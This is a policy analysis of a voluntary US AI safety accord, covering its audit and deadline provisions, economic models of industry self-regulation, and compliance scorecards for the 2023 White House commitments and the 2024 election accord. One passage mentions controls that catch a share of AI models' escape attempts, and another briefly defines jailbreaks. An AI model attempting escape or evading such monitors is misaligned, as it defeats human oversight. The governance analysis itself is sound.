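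Company B also gets better publicity, because it can announce that an independent auditor found no problems while journalists write about Company A's faulty monitor. If customers cannot tell the two reviews apart, Company A has paid more and received worse publicity, so it may be tempted to hire Company B's consultants next year.

People who sell audits have raised this concern themselves. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor who wants the accord to include rules for his profession warns that auditors who do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those who don't. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the problem a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance services, and both writers could gain business from stricter rules. Whatever their motives, the concern follows from the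 wording that Company B's review is enough.

The wording allows a review like Company B's, but that doesn't show that any of the six companies will buy one. Eastland reports that several of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators. These companies may well choose serious ones.

### The dates set in December

The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026 and agreed on dates. According to CNA (2026), the White House announced these milestones:

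- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor.
- By the same day, they will announce a process for putting in place internal controls that monitor the alignment of their models in critical areas.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have "minimum internal standards for internal controls".
- Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance with the accord.

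Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news outlet Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. It clearly does in one respect, because in September a company could have put off hiring an auditor for years while claiming to be working on it, but from 1 January 2027 a signatory without an auditor will have missed a deadline it had accepted.

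But the December deadline only requires companies to hire an auditor, and none of the announced milestones sets a date for the first assessment. Companies A and B from the example would both meet the deadline on the day they signed their contracts. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December, the board committee could meet a month later with little or no audit evidence.

The commitment on the board committee is also softer than the others. A company whose committee has not met by 31 January can say that it aimed to hold the meeting and failed. The caution may have ordinary reasons, since boards plan their meetings well ahead and some companies may need to appoint new directors first. Still, the December statement gives the committee a more definite job than it had in September. It must now review whether the company complies with the accord, although this means the company would still judge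 its own compliance.

The "minimum internal standards" are harder to interpret. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes them as minimum standards for AI oversight, which could suggest one minimum for the whole industry. The White House's own phrase fits better with each of the six companies writing its own standards. In that case, a company could meet the January deadline by writing down what it already does.

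The description of the auditor's task also changed, which could be important. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the controls were operating as intended. In the December statement, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Taken literally, this is a bigger job, because the auditor would have to judge whether a control that catches 60% of escape attempts is good enough, and keep monitoring after the first report. Officials are more likely to have summarised the accord loosely than the companies are to have agreed to a wider audit. The auditors' contracts would show which happened, but no milestone requires the companies to publish them.

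Most of the four layers have a timeline, with firm dates for some steps and a target date for the board. The accord leaves open who chooses the auditor, what access the auditor gets, whether anyone outside the company reads its findings, and what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

### Who oversees the accord

On the day of the signing, Trump said that he would name someone to oversee the accord and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", AP reported. In October he created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

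The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the meeting began a 120-day period for the task force to work out how the government should handle AI. Counted from that meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines. The task force should therefore know which milestones the companies have met before it makes its recommendations. This may give the companies a stronger reason to meet the milestones than anything in the accord.

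Clayton told CNBC that the meeting had produced "a protocol and path" for making sure the companies implement the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). He did not describe the protocol in that remark. The December deadlines may be its first result.

NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* summarises further plans from the White House's account of the October meeting. The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology will report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force will also develop ways for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). This would fill a gap in the accord, whose signatories did not promise to tell the government about any incident.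 A committee that includes the Justice Department and the FTC will coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection.

The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting. These accounts also don't mention any power to inspect a signatory, read an auditor's report or punish a missed deadline. The FTC can already act against companies that deceive their customers, so a signatory that advertised an audit it never had could face action under consumer law. It would be much harder for the FTC to act against a company that truthfully advertised Company B's two-day review.

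Officials have no formal say in the choice of auditor, but they may influence it informally. Eastland reports that the administration had distrusted the groups best suited to reviewing frontier models, because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Trump moved away from that position by endorsing external auditors, and some likely reviewers have already met the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House might still avoid an evaluator whom officials dislike, even if it is the most capable one.

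### The dispute over vagueness

AP reported that some experts objected to the accord's vague, broad language, and quoted Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. Pascal said that the only way to reduce the harm to Americans is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, so a more precise voluntary text would not satisfy him.

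NDTV Profit also reported that Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, thought Trump was not serious about the dangers of AI. His criticism is of the president and does not identify a fault in any clause. The text itself is better evidence that the accord is vague, because it omits dates and relies on standards that each company sets for itself.

In a post that The Western Journal reproduced, Zuckerberg defended the accord, calling it a "significant positive step" that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to the controls and audits. This overstates the support, since Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Still, broad support has some value, and strict rules for auditors might have lost the support of Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which had opposed a standards body that summer. Amodei wanted much more but signed the accord as a start.

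Mowshowitz expects the companies to keep these promises because they are so basic. He finds it hard to imagine a company admitting in public that it has no robust controls or no team to check them. If he is right, the companies will largely comply with the accord, but their compliance will be little evidence of whether signing it made any difference.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, offered AP a different defence. He thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in making models safer. This is a good argument against fixing testing methods in advance. If the companies had named a test in September, developers could have trained their models to pass it, and researchers with a better test might have struggled to get it adopted.

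But his argument covers only some of the gaps. A company could publish a summary of each audit, or promise not to dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding, without limiting anyone's choice of method. Deadlines wouldn't limit that choice either, and the companies accepted several about nine weeks after the signing. This suggests they could have agreed to a more exact text in September, although some may have accepted deadlines in December only because they had already signed.

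## What economic models predict about accords written by industry

Signing an accord usually places some burden on a company, even if the text is vague. Economists have studied since the 1990s why firms accept such burdens when no law requires it, mostly by looking at factory pollution. A firm may want to avoid a stricter law or convince customers that it is careful, or it may be willing to take more care as long as its rivals do the same. The firm's motive affects whether an accord changes what it does and how much it matters who writes the accord.

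### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluting firm that can reach a voluntary agreement. If they don't, a legislature may impose a requirement. The regulatory threat is how likely the firm thinks this is. With a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides, and a greater threat generally leads to a stricter agreement.

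Suppose we could measure safety on a scale, and an AI developer would choose level 4 if left to itself. Raising safety to a higher level, a, costs the developer (a − 4)², so each further step costs more than the last. A law requiring level 10 has a 0.25 chance of passing.

The law would cost the developer (10 − 4)² = 36, so its expected cost of waiting is 0.25 × 36 = 9. A voluntary level of 7 would also cost it 9, so it will accept any level up to 7. If everyone waits, the public can expect an average level of

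0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5.

A government that bargains hard might get an accord at 7, which is 1.5 better than waiting. Any accord between 5.5 and 7 would leave both sides better off, because the developer would rather make a moderately expensive promise than run a one-in-four risk of a very expensive law.

*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) proves a more general version of this result, in which bargaining power determines where in the range the two sides settle. In the model, a government may accept slightly less than it could expect on average from waiting, because an agreement is certain and saves the effort of passing a law.

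### When the industry sets the level

Now suppose that the industry writes the accord and sets the level at 4.5. Practice improves from 4, so comparing the developer before and after would show a real gain. But if legislators drop the law because of the accord, the public gets 4.5 when it could have expected 5.5. This is the danger of forestalling, which means offering a voluntary measure to prevent a stricter binding rule.

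How much harm this does depends on how likely the law was. If p is the chance of the law, the developer will accept any level up to 4 + 6√p, and the public can expect 4 + 6p from waiting:

| Chance of the law | Highest level the developer accepts | Expected level without an accord | Accord at 4.5 that ends the threat | Accord at 4.5 that leaves the threat in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5.2 | 4.24 | 4.5 | 4.72 |
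| 0.25 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.88 |
| 0.64 | 8.8 | 7.84 | 4.5 | 8.02 |

If the chance of a law is below one in twelve, the public is better off with even the industry's weak accord than waiting for the law. Above that, an accord at 4.5 that ends the threat of a law makes the public worse off, and the loss grows as the law becomes more likely.

The last column shows that the same accord always helps if legislators carry on as before. An accord could also make the law less likely without ruling it out. If the chance of the law starts at 0.25, the accord at 4.5 still raises expected safety as long as the chance stays above about 0.18. A fall of about seven percentage points would therefore cancel the gain, and nobody can estimate the chance of a law that precisely.

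Signing an accord at 4.5 that leaves the threat of the law in place would raise the developer's expected cost from 9 to about 9.2. A developer that cared only about these costs would sign only if it expected the accord to make the law less likely. If it signs without expecting that, it may already be at 4.5, in which case signing changes neither its costs nor its behavior, or it may be thinking of its customers or rivals.

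### Why anyone would accept too little

A government may give up an expected 5.5 for a certain 4.5 because politics is expensive. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; journal version 2000) modelled forestalling as a three-stage game. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, and if they do, both sides spend money on influencing the government. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

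Suppose a campaign would win consumers a rule worth 10 to them but would cost them 4. They would gain 6, so a voluntary measure worth 6 leaves them no reason to campaign. If the campaign would cost them 12, they would not start one, and firms would not need to offer anything. Firms therefore have to offer more as the cost of campaigning falls, but if it falls too far, they may have to offer so much that they would rather fight the law.

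Maxwell and colleagues showed that, in this model, consumers and firms both do better when voluntary measures forestall a law than they would under a law with no voluntary measures, as long as neither side's lobbying changes the effectiveness of the other's too much. Consumers can still lobby for a law if firms offer too little, so they accept an offer only when they gain by it.

But the proof assumes that the firms cannot abandon the voluntary measure and that consumers know what it is worth. Neither assumption fits the White House accord well. Its signatories face no legal penalty for breaking it, and outsiders may be unable to tell a two-day audit from a three-month one. If consumers mistake a measure worth 2 for one worth 6, they will call off a campaign that would have gained them 6.

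A weak accord can also be a sign that a law was already unlikely. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers governments that turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has made a tax impossible. In 2026, this explanation fits the proposed FINRA-style regulator, which had stalled before Zuckerberg drafted anything. It fits the bills still before Congress less well, because the accord could still affect them.

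In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm can also get a weaker agreement by improving safety a little on its own before it negotiates, because officials then have less reason to push for a law. Suppose our developer moves from 4 to 5, and the chance of the law falls from 0.25 to 0.1. Its expected cost of waiting is now 0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.5, so the highest level it will accept falls from 7 to about 6.1.

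Fleckinger and Glachant found that a firm makes this early improvement only when the regulator is a strong bargainer. If the regulator goes straight to legislation instead of negotiating, the improvement helps the public because it remains even if the bill fails. The improvement harms the public only if officials can make a law more likely, and the harm disappears if they can change only how strict the law is.

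### Several companies at the table

When a law threatens several firms, each would like the others to do just enough to prevent it. Segerson and Miceli found that this free riding can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000) showed in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* that some firms may still have a reason to sign when their industry is threatened with an emissions tax.

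Suppose that a law would cost each of the twelve AI companies in the earlier example about auditors 10, and that legislators will drop it if at least six companies adopt a measure that costs each of them 8. Once exactly six have signed, none of them wants to leave, because leaving would bring back the law and raise its cost from 8 to 10. The accord is therefore stable, even though the other six companies pay nothing.

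The least willing company can also have a large influence on the terms. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) describes several firms negotiating with a regulator. The firm most opposed to controls essentially determines the outcome, a result Manzini called the "toughest firm principle". If the principle also holds for accords that executives negotiate among themselves, the text of the White House accord is a poor guide to what Anthropic or OpenAI will do.

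### Certificates and clubs

A company may also sign to reassure people who cannot inspect its work. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) studied this motive in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, using ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. They theorised that firms seek certification to reassure business partners who lack information or fear that the firm will take advantage of them.

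A certificate can distinguish careful developers from careless ones only if careless developers find it too expensive. Suppose customers will pay 5 more to a developer they believe is careful. A serious audit costs a careful developer 2 and a careless one 8, because the careless developer must first repair its faults. Only the careful developer buys the audit, so customers can infer that a developer with the certificate is careful. If the certificate instead required only a two-day review costing either developer 1, both would buy it and customers could not use it to tell them apart.

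Even a reliable certificate may not change what a company does. The careful developer in this example was already careful before the audit. The audit changes behavior if a careless developer improves to get the extra 5, which it would do if improving cost less than 5 in total.

Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, treated voluntary programmes as clubs. A club good is one that members can share without using it up and that outsiders can be kept from enjoying. In an environmental programme, the good is the reputation that comes with membership. A member that doesn't do the work still benefits from it, so a club needs a way to catch and punish cheats. Without one, careless companies have the most to gain from joining, and their failures can eventually make membership worthless to everyone.

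Strict clubs have a different problem, which Coglianese and Nash described in *Government Clubs* as a tension between attracting members and upholding standards. An AI accord with a demanding audit might attract two companies, while one with a vague audit attracts six. Which accord is better for safety depends on how much each signatory changes its behavior.

The standard a club sets also depends on who runs it. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) compares governments, environmental groups and industries as sponsors. An industry sponsor raises the standard only as long as customers will pay for the improvement. Suppose one extra step of safety costs each company 3 and is worth 5 to its customers and 4 to everyone else. A second step also costs 3 but is worth only 2 to customers and again 4 to everyone else. The industry stops after the first step, although the second would bring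 benefits of 6 for a cost of 3.

The gap between the industry's standard and the best one therefore grows with the benefits to people who are not customers. This is a bad sign for industry-written rules on frontier AI, because the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may never have bought anything from the developer. But van 't Veld and Kotchen found that a government may do better to let industry sponsor the club if it cannot control how many firms join and the wider public benefits are small.

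### When rivals hold a company back

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition can push AI companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. If one company cuts its testing to release a model sooner, the others fall behind unless they cut theirs too, and all of them may end up in the same order as before but with riskier models. This is the best case for a joint promise, and it holds even without a threat of law or customers who care about audits.

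Suppose that two companies each choose whether to be careful or to rush, with these results for A and B:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6 and 6 | 1 and 8 |
| A rushes | 8 and 1 | 3 and 3 |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and each gets a payoff of 3, when each could have had 6 if neither rushed. A promise alone does not change this. If a company loses 3 when it is caught breaking its promise, rushing stops being worthwhile only if outsiders catch it more than two-thirds of the time.

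But suppose that a company rushing alone gets only 5, perhaps because its own staff would object. Each company now prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do. A joint promise to be careful can then be enough without any penalty, provided both companies believe it. The accord would have high additionality, because neither company would have been careful without it.

Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make cooperation easier. The first is trust between developers. The other four correspond to the numbers in the table: a high reward when everyone is careful (6), a small loss for being careful alone (1), a small gain from rushing alone (8) and a bad result when everyone rushes (3). An accord can help by changing any of these numbers or by giving each company better reasons to trust the others.

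As written, the White House accord does little to build trust between rivals, because it doesn't give them access to each other's audit reports. The regular meetings may help more, if companies show each other their results. Companies that are careful can also still lose ground to developers outside the accord. Zuckerberg warned in August that a month's delay would help China, and an American accord does nothing to reduce that risk.

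Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues contrasted a safety race with a price war, in which the firms lose but the public gets lower prices. Antitrust law rightly protects price competition, but Maxwell and colleagues thought it should let firms coordinate on pollution control, because free riding could otherwise prevent a voluntary measure that would benefit everyone. This is a reason to welcome the accord's clause on meetings, as long as the companies discuss tests and safeguards, not prices.

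### Predictions that evidence could test

These models lead to six predictions:

1. Signatories do more when a law is likely. Their improvements should come while a serious bill is moving and slow down once it fails.
2. Monitoring and sanctions increase the effect. Companies should change more under an accord that lets outsiders detect a broken promise and makes breaking it costly.
3. Weak programmes attract free riders. If joining is cheap and nobody checks, the members should include companies that do no more than non-members.
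4. Late joiners do less than founders. Once most of an industry has signed, staying out looks bad, and a company may join mainly to avoid attention.
5. Standards that industry writes are lowest, compared with what would be best for society, where most of the harm falls on outsiders.
6. A joint promise matters most for measures that would put a company behind its rivals, such as a delay before release. It matters least for measures that already pay for themselves.

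The fourth prediction is the least certain. Ferron Vilchez (2016) cited research suggesting that the first firms to adopt ISO 14001 wanted greater efficiency or legal compliance, while later ones may have been more interested in looking legitimate. But late joiners may also have more to change, since they might need to build a safety team from scratch, while a founder that already met the standard has nothing to change.

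The predictions can also help distinguish companies' motives. If signatories keep improving their safety practices after every relevant bill has failed, fear of a law is unlikely to be the main reason. If they delay a release only after rivals agree to do the same, competition was probably keeping them from delaying sooner.

### Where the assumptions may fail for AI companies

The worked example assumes that safety is a single number with a known cost, which is not true of frontier models. Askell and colleagues warned that even people who understand a system's technical details may find its safety very hard to measure. A developer could sincerely believe that it is at level 7 when it is at 4, and an accord set at level 7 would then not change its behavior. Segerson (2020), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Food Safety Approaches*, made a similar point about contaminated food, comparing cases that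 differed mainly in how correctly producers and consumers perceived the risk.

Some AI companies also say they want regulation, as Amodei's and Hassabis's proposals showed. Such companies might benefit from a law that also binds their rivals, and if so, the government gains no leverage by threatening to pass one. They might sign a weak accord because they see it as a step towards a law.

But a company can want a law and still prefer a weak one. De Bettignies and Robinson modelled firms that lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from being "good citizens" when the rules are bad. A developer could, for example, call for regulation, help to keep it mild and then advertise that it does more than the law requires. A company's public support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of what it would accept in a bill.

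Companies can also work to change the chance that a law passes. Segerson and Miceli (1998) treated that chance as fixed in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, as Fleckinger and Glachant noted. In one version of Fleckinger and Glachant's model, it equals the regulator's share of what the regulator and the firm together spend on persuading legislators, so if the regulator spends 1 and the firm spends 3, the chance is 0.25. AI executives have cheaper methods, such as the calls to Trump against the FINRA-style regulator.

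The example also assumes that a law would work perfectly. Suppose legislators require level 10 but poor drafting and weak enforcement produce only 6. The expected level without an accord is then 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.5, which is what the industry offered. Glachant (2004) compared voluntary agreements that are not legally binding with laws from a legislature that polluters can lobby. The agreements never achieved the best outcome for society, but in some cases they did better than the law. A fair comparison therefore has to set an accord against the law that Congress would probably pass, as agencies would enforce it.

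Finally, companies may keep a promise so that people will believe the next one. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, showed that a firm that deals with consumers repeatedly can have reason to build a good environmental reputation, even though it would choose low quality in a single sale. This incentive is strongest when the firm expects many more dealings. Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid AI progress could make development more like a game that companies play only once. A developer that expects to be far ahead of its rivals in two years has less reason to care whether they will trust its promises in five.

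## Scorecards of the 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 election accord

To find out whether companies kept their voluntary promises, outsiders have mostly built compliance scorecards. They split a promise into yes-or-no items, search public documents for evidence on each item, mark every company and add up the marks.

Researchers have scored companies against the White House commitments of 2023 and, more loosely, the Munich election accord of 2024. The Munich accord is the closest precedent for the 2026 accord because the industry wrote both.

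### The eight commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust.

Under safety, the companies promised to red-team their models, or have people attack them to find faults. They would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, models' use of tools, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. They also promised to "work toward" sharing information about risks with each other and governments.

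On security, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, and to reward outsiders who reported faults. On trust, they promised to label AI-made audio and images, publish a report on each significant new model, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. The companies promised to limit access to model weights to "those whose job function requires it", which an employee could verify. They also committed "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, and nobody could tell when a company had done enough of either.

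In the July text, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one, so a later signer's new model could be covered even if it only matched GPT-4.

### How the companies were scored

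The most detailed scorecard comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 items, each an excerpt from the White House text, and marked all 16 signatories 1 or 0 on each item, using information available by 31 December 2024.

They counted only what the companies themselves had published, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They searched company documents by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find more. A score of 1 meant that the documents showed the company had met the item. A 0 meant that the search had not found enough evidence, so the company had not necessarily broken its promise.

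Two authors marked every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 75.6%. All four authors then discussed the other 117. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so this agreement is well above chance. But the people writing the rubric initially read the evidence differently in almost a quarter of cases.

### One item worked through

A company's score on the promise to limit access to model weights could depend on a few words. To earn the mark, the company had to state that only staff who needed the weights for their jobs could access them. Limits on access to data or code did not count.

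Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes tools for managing access, but Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic a 0 because they found no specific statement that these tools restrict access to the model weights.

Google got a 1 for limiting access to staff who need it for business purposes, based on a general document about protecting its production services. Cohere had stated that only employees who needed cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools for their role could use them, but it got a 0 on the grounds that cloud infrastructure is not the same as model weights. The published reasons don't explain why Google's general description was enough and Cohere's was not.

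Each item is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total. If Anthropic had earned this one, it would have tied with OpenAI for first place and had a perfect score on weight security. Anthropic could perhaps have earned the item by adding a sentence to its policy, without changing who had access to the weights.

### Results

The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, or four items out of 30, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

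The averages for the eight commitments differ even more:

| Commitment | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting faults | 2 | 34% |
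| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The 92% for labelling is inflated because half of the companies did not make audio or image models and got full marks by default. But the eight that did averaged about 84%, more than the average for any other commitment. Many of them follow a technical standard from an industry coalition, so they had a ready-made way to comply.

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for model weight security, 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which does not build frontier models. The average is 22.9% if Palantir gets full marks by default and 17% if it gets zero. Ten other companies scored zero, and no company that had to show evidence met all three items.

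This result is worrying, but disclosure is a weaker measure here than elsewhere because companies have good reason not to describe their defences against thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed something on each item, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker.

Companies have less excuse for silence about rewards for reporting faults, since outsiders can't claim a reward they don't know exists. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, though at least four of them ran reward schemes. Wang and colleagues gave those four no marks because Apple's scheme did not cover its AI systems, Palantir and Salesforce did not say that theirs did, and Cohere published too little about how its scheme worked.

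Even here, the rubric is stricter than the commitment. The White House text lets a company either set up a new reward scheme or add its AI systems to an existing one. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate items, so a company that kept its promise by doing one of them could score only 50%. Inflection lost a mark for not extending an existing scheme, although it didn't have one. If either option earned full marks, the average would rise from 34% to 50%.

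In their public reports, all 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only five met the item on reporting safety evaluations, which required tests for severe risks such as those involving weapons or child safety. This fits the economic prediction that a promise adds least when the promised measure is already profitable. Companies would probably have advertised their models' abilities without any accord.

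The total also depends on how many items each commitment has. Public reporting has seven and model weight security has three, so publishing documents counts for more than twice as much as protecting the weights. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, the overall average falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google, while OpenAI stays first and Apple last.

### Founders and later signers

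The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The later group had two months less to comply, but both groups had over 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. This selection effect would produce the same gap even if signing had changed nothing.

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, fits the scores better than signing date does. The six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. All six members had signed in July. The only other July signer, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that the signing date itself explains little.

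Under the rubric, Forum membership was enough to earn two marks for sharing information, which explains at most about 7 points of the members' 34-point lead. The rest could come from the members' size, their greater experience with frontier models or help they got from the Forum.

The White House commitments may also have helped produce the Forum. In them, companies promised to "establish or join a forum" for safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this one in the same month. But they could equally have promised a forum because they were already planning one.

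### What the companies said for themselves

A year after the first signing, MIT Technology Review had tried a simpler check by asking the seven original signatories what they had done. All but Inflection replied. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago* summarises the result as welcome progress on red-teaming and watermarks, with doubt about what the commitments had changed. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also written a year on, called adherence "patchy". Wang and colleagues thought their own findings largely agreed with MIT Technology Review's.

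Several companies also published accounts of their compliance, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of these accounts. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting, because they thought sharing with companies and governments had to include more than public information. Meta's reading is self-serving but not absurd, since the White House text does not require the information to be confidential.

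### What the Munich accord committed companies to

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) lists eight steps that the signatories promised to take "through 2024". They would develop ways to identify AI-made media, assess their models for election risks, look for deceptive content on their platforms and respond to it. They would also share good practice, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and help voters recognise fakes.

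Most of this wording commits a company only to trying. For example, platforms agreed to be "seeking to detect" deceptive content, so a platform that looked for fakes and missed them all would have kept its promise. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported that the companies had agreed to adopt "reasonable precautions", but the accord's stated goal is "researching, investing in, and/or deploying" such precautions, which a company could meet by research alone.

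The 2024 election accord did not cover models intended for research or mainly for business customers. It also defined deceptive content as audio, video and images, so it did not cover a chatbot telling a voter in writing to turn up on the wrong day.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, warned in 2024 that the pledges were unenforceable and included no way to measure progress. Three months after the signing, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had not yet seen enough concrete action.

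### The Brennan Center's review

A year after the signing, when the accord had 27 signatories, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what they had reported. The companies had been given three chances:

| Request | Who asked | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee | 85% |
| September 2024 | The accord's own website | Less than half |
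| December 2024 | Brennan Center | 12 of 27, or 44% |

Warner got almost twice the response rate of the Brennan Center, perhaps because a senator, unlike a research institute, can write laws. Warner also asked first, so some companies may have felt they had already answered. The Brennan Center's timing may have lowered its rate too. Its request to Amazon, published in its file of company responses (Brennan Center, 2025), went out on 18 December with a deadline of 16 January, so the holidays took up much of the time to reply.

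Six companies answered all three requests: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Across the three requests, the companies that replied covered only 66.4% of the eight commitments on average.

In the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), reviewers rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met. If a company provided no information about a commitment, they rated it as not met. They excused companies from commitments that did not apply to them. For example, ARM, which designs processors, did not need a policy on deceptive posts. The final table shows each company's best rating from the three requests.

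Google's ratings on public education reflected how much it wrote about the commitment. In its update for the accord's website, Google wrote in general terms that it supported media literacy, and the reviewers rated the commitment as partly met. They rated the same commitment as met based on Google's reply to Warner, which described election information panels and a €25 million investment.

Failing ratings are even harder to interpret. In 65.5% of the cases where reviewers recorded a commitment as not met, the company had not submitted a report. We can learn from those ratings that the company did not respond to a request, but almost nothing about its conduct.

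Silence was not clearly a breach either. The signatories had promised the public transparency, which they could provide by publishing a policy, but they had not promised to answer letters. Still, it was reasonable to expect companies that had publicly pledged transparency to explain themselves when asked.

The reviewers accepted the companies' statements without verifying them. Many of the statements contained nothing to verify. X, for example, told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no particular measure. The accord set no common metrics and gave outsiders no right to audit the companies' claims, so even the detailed replies were only self-reports.

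Election results cannot fill this gap. The Brennan Center noted that there was no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election. The signatories' precautions may have helped, but such evidence would also be missing if the danger was smaller than people feared, or if fakes did damage that nobody could trace.

### Why a score does not measure an effect

A score based on public statements can differ from what companies do. Suppose ten companies promise to restrict access to their model weights. Eight do so, and five of those eight publish the fact. One of the other two publishes a vague statement that satisfies the scorers. The score is 6 out of 10, although eight companies kept the promise. If all eight publish the next year, the score rises to 9, even though no company has changed who can access its weights.

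But even a score that perfectly matched conduct would not show why the companies behaved as they did. Wang and colleagues did not give the companies a baseline score from before they signed, and they counted earlier work as compliance. Their search prompt asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signing, and some of the evidence is even older. Salesforce's mark for protecting children rests on a 2019 source, and Meta's marks for climate research and AI education rest on 2022 publications. The commitments cannot have caused the companies to start this work, though they may have caused them to continue it.

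The scorecard also has no control group, because every company on it had signed. Applying the 30 items to documents from before July 2023, and to developers such as Mistral and xAI, which signed at Seoul in 2024 but not at the White House in 2023, would allow a difference-in-differences estimate like the one for auditors. That estimate would still measure changes in what companies publish, and companies that had just made public promises would have a new reason to publish what they were already doing.

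A scorecard is better at ruling out an effect than at showing one. If a company has not done something 15 months after promising it, the accord has not yet made it do so. A lack of public evidence is a fairly strong sign that a company has no reward scheme, since it would have to advertise one, but a very weak sign that it has no programme to catch disloyal staff, which it might prefer to keep quiet.

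### Promises that would be easier to check

Wang and colleagues blame some of these problems on how the White House worded the commitments. They gave Meta the mark for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Because of cases like this, they question whether such broad commitments mean anything.

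They recommend that each commitment include a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments to fit the company, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that builds no models to protect model weights. The White House had begun to do this in 2024, when it gave Meta and Microsoft different commitments on image-based sexual abuse to suit their platforms.

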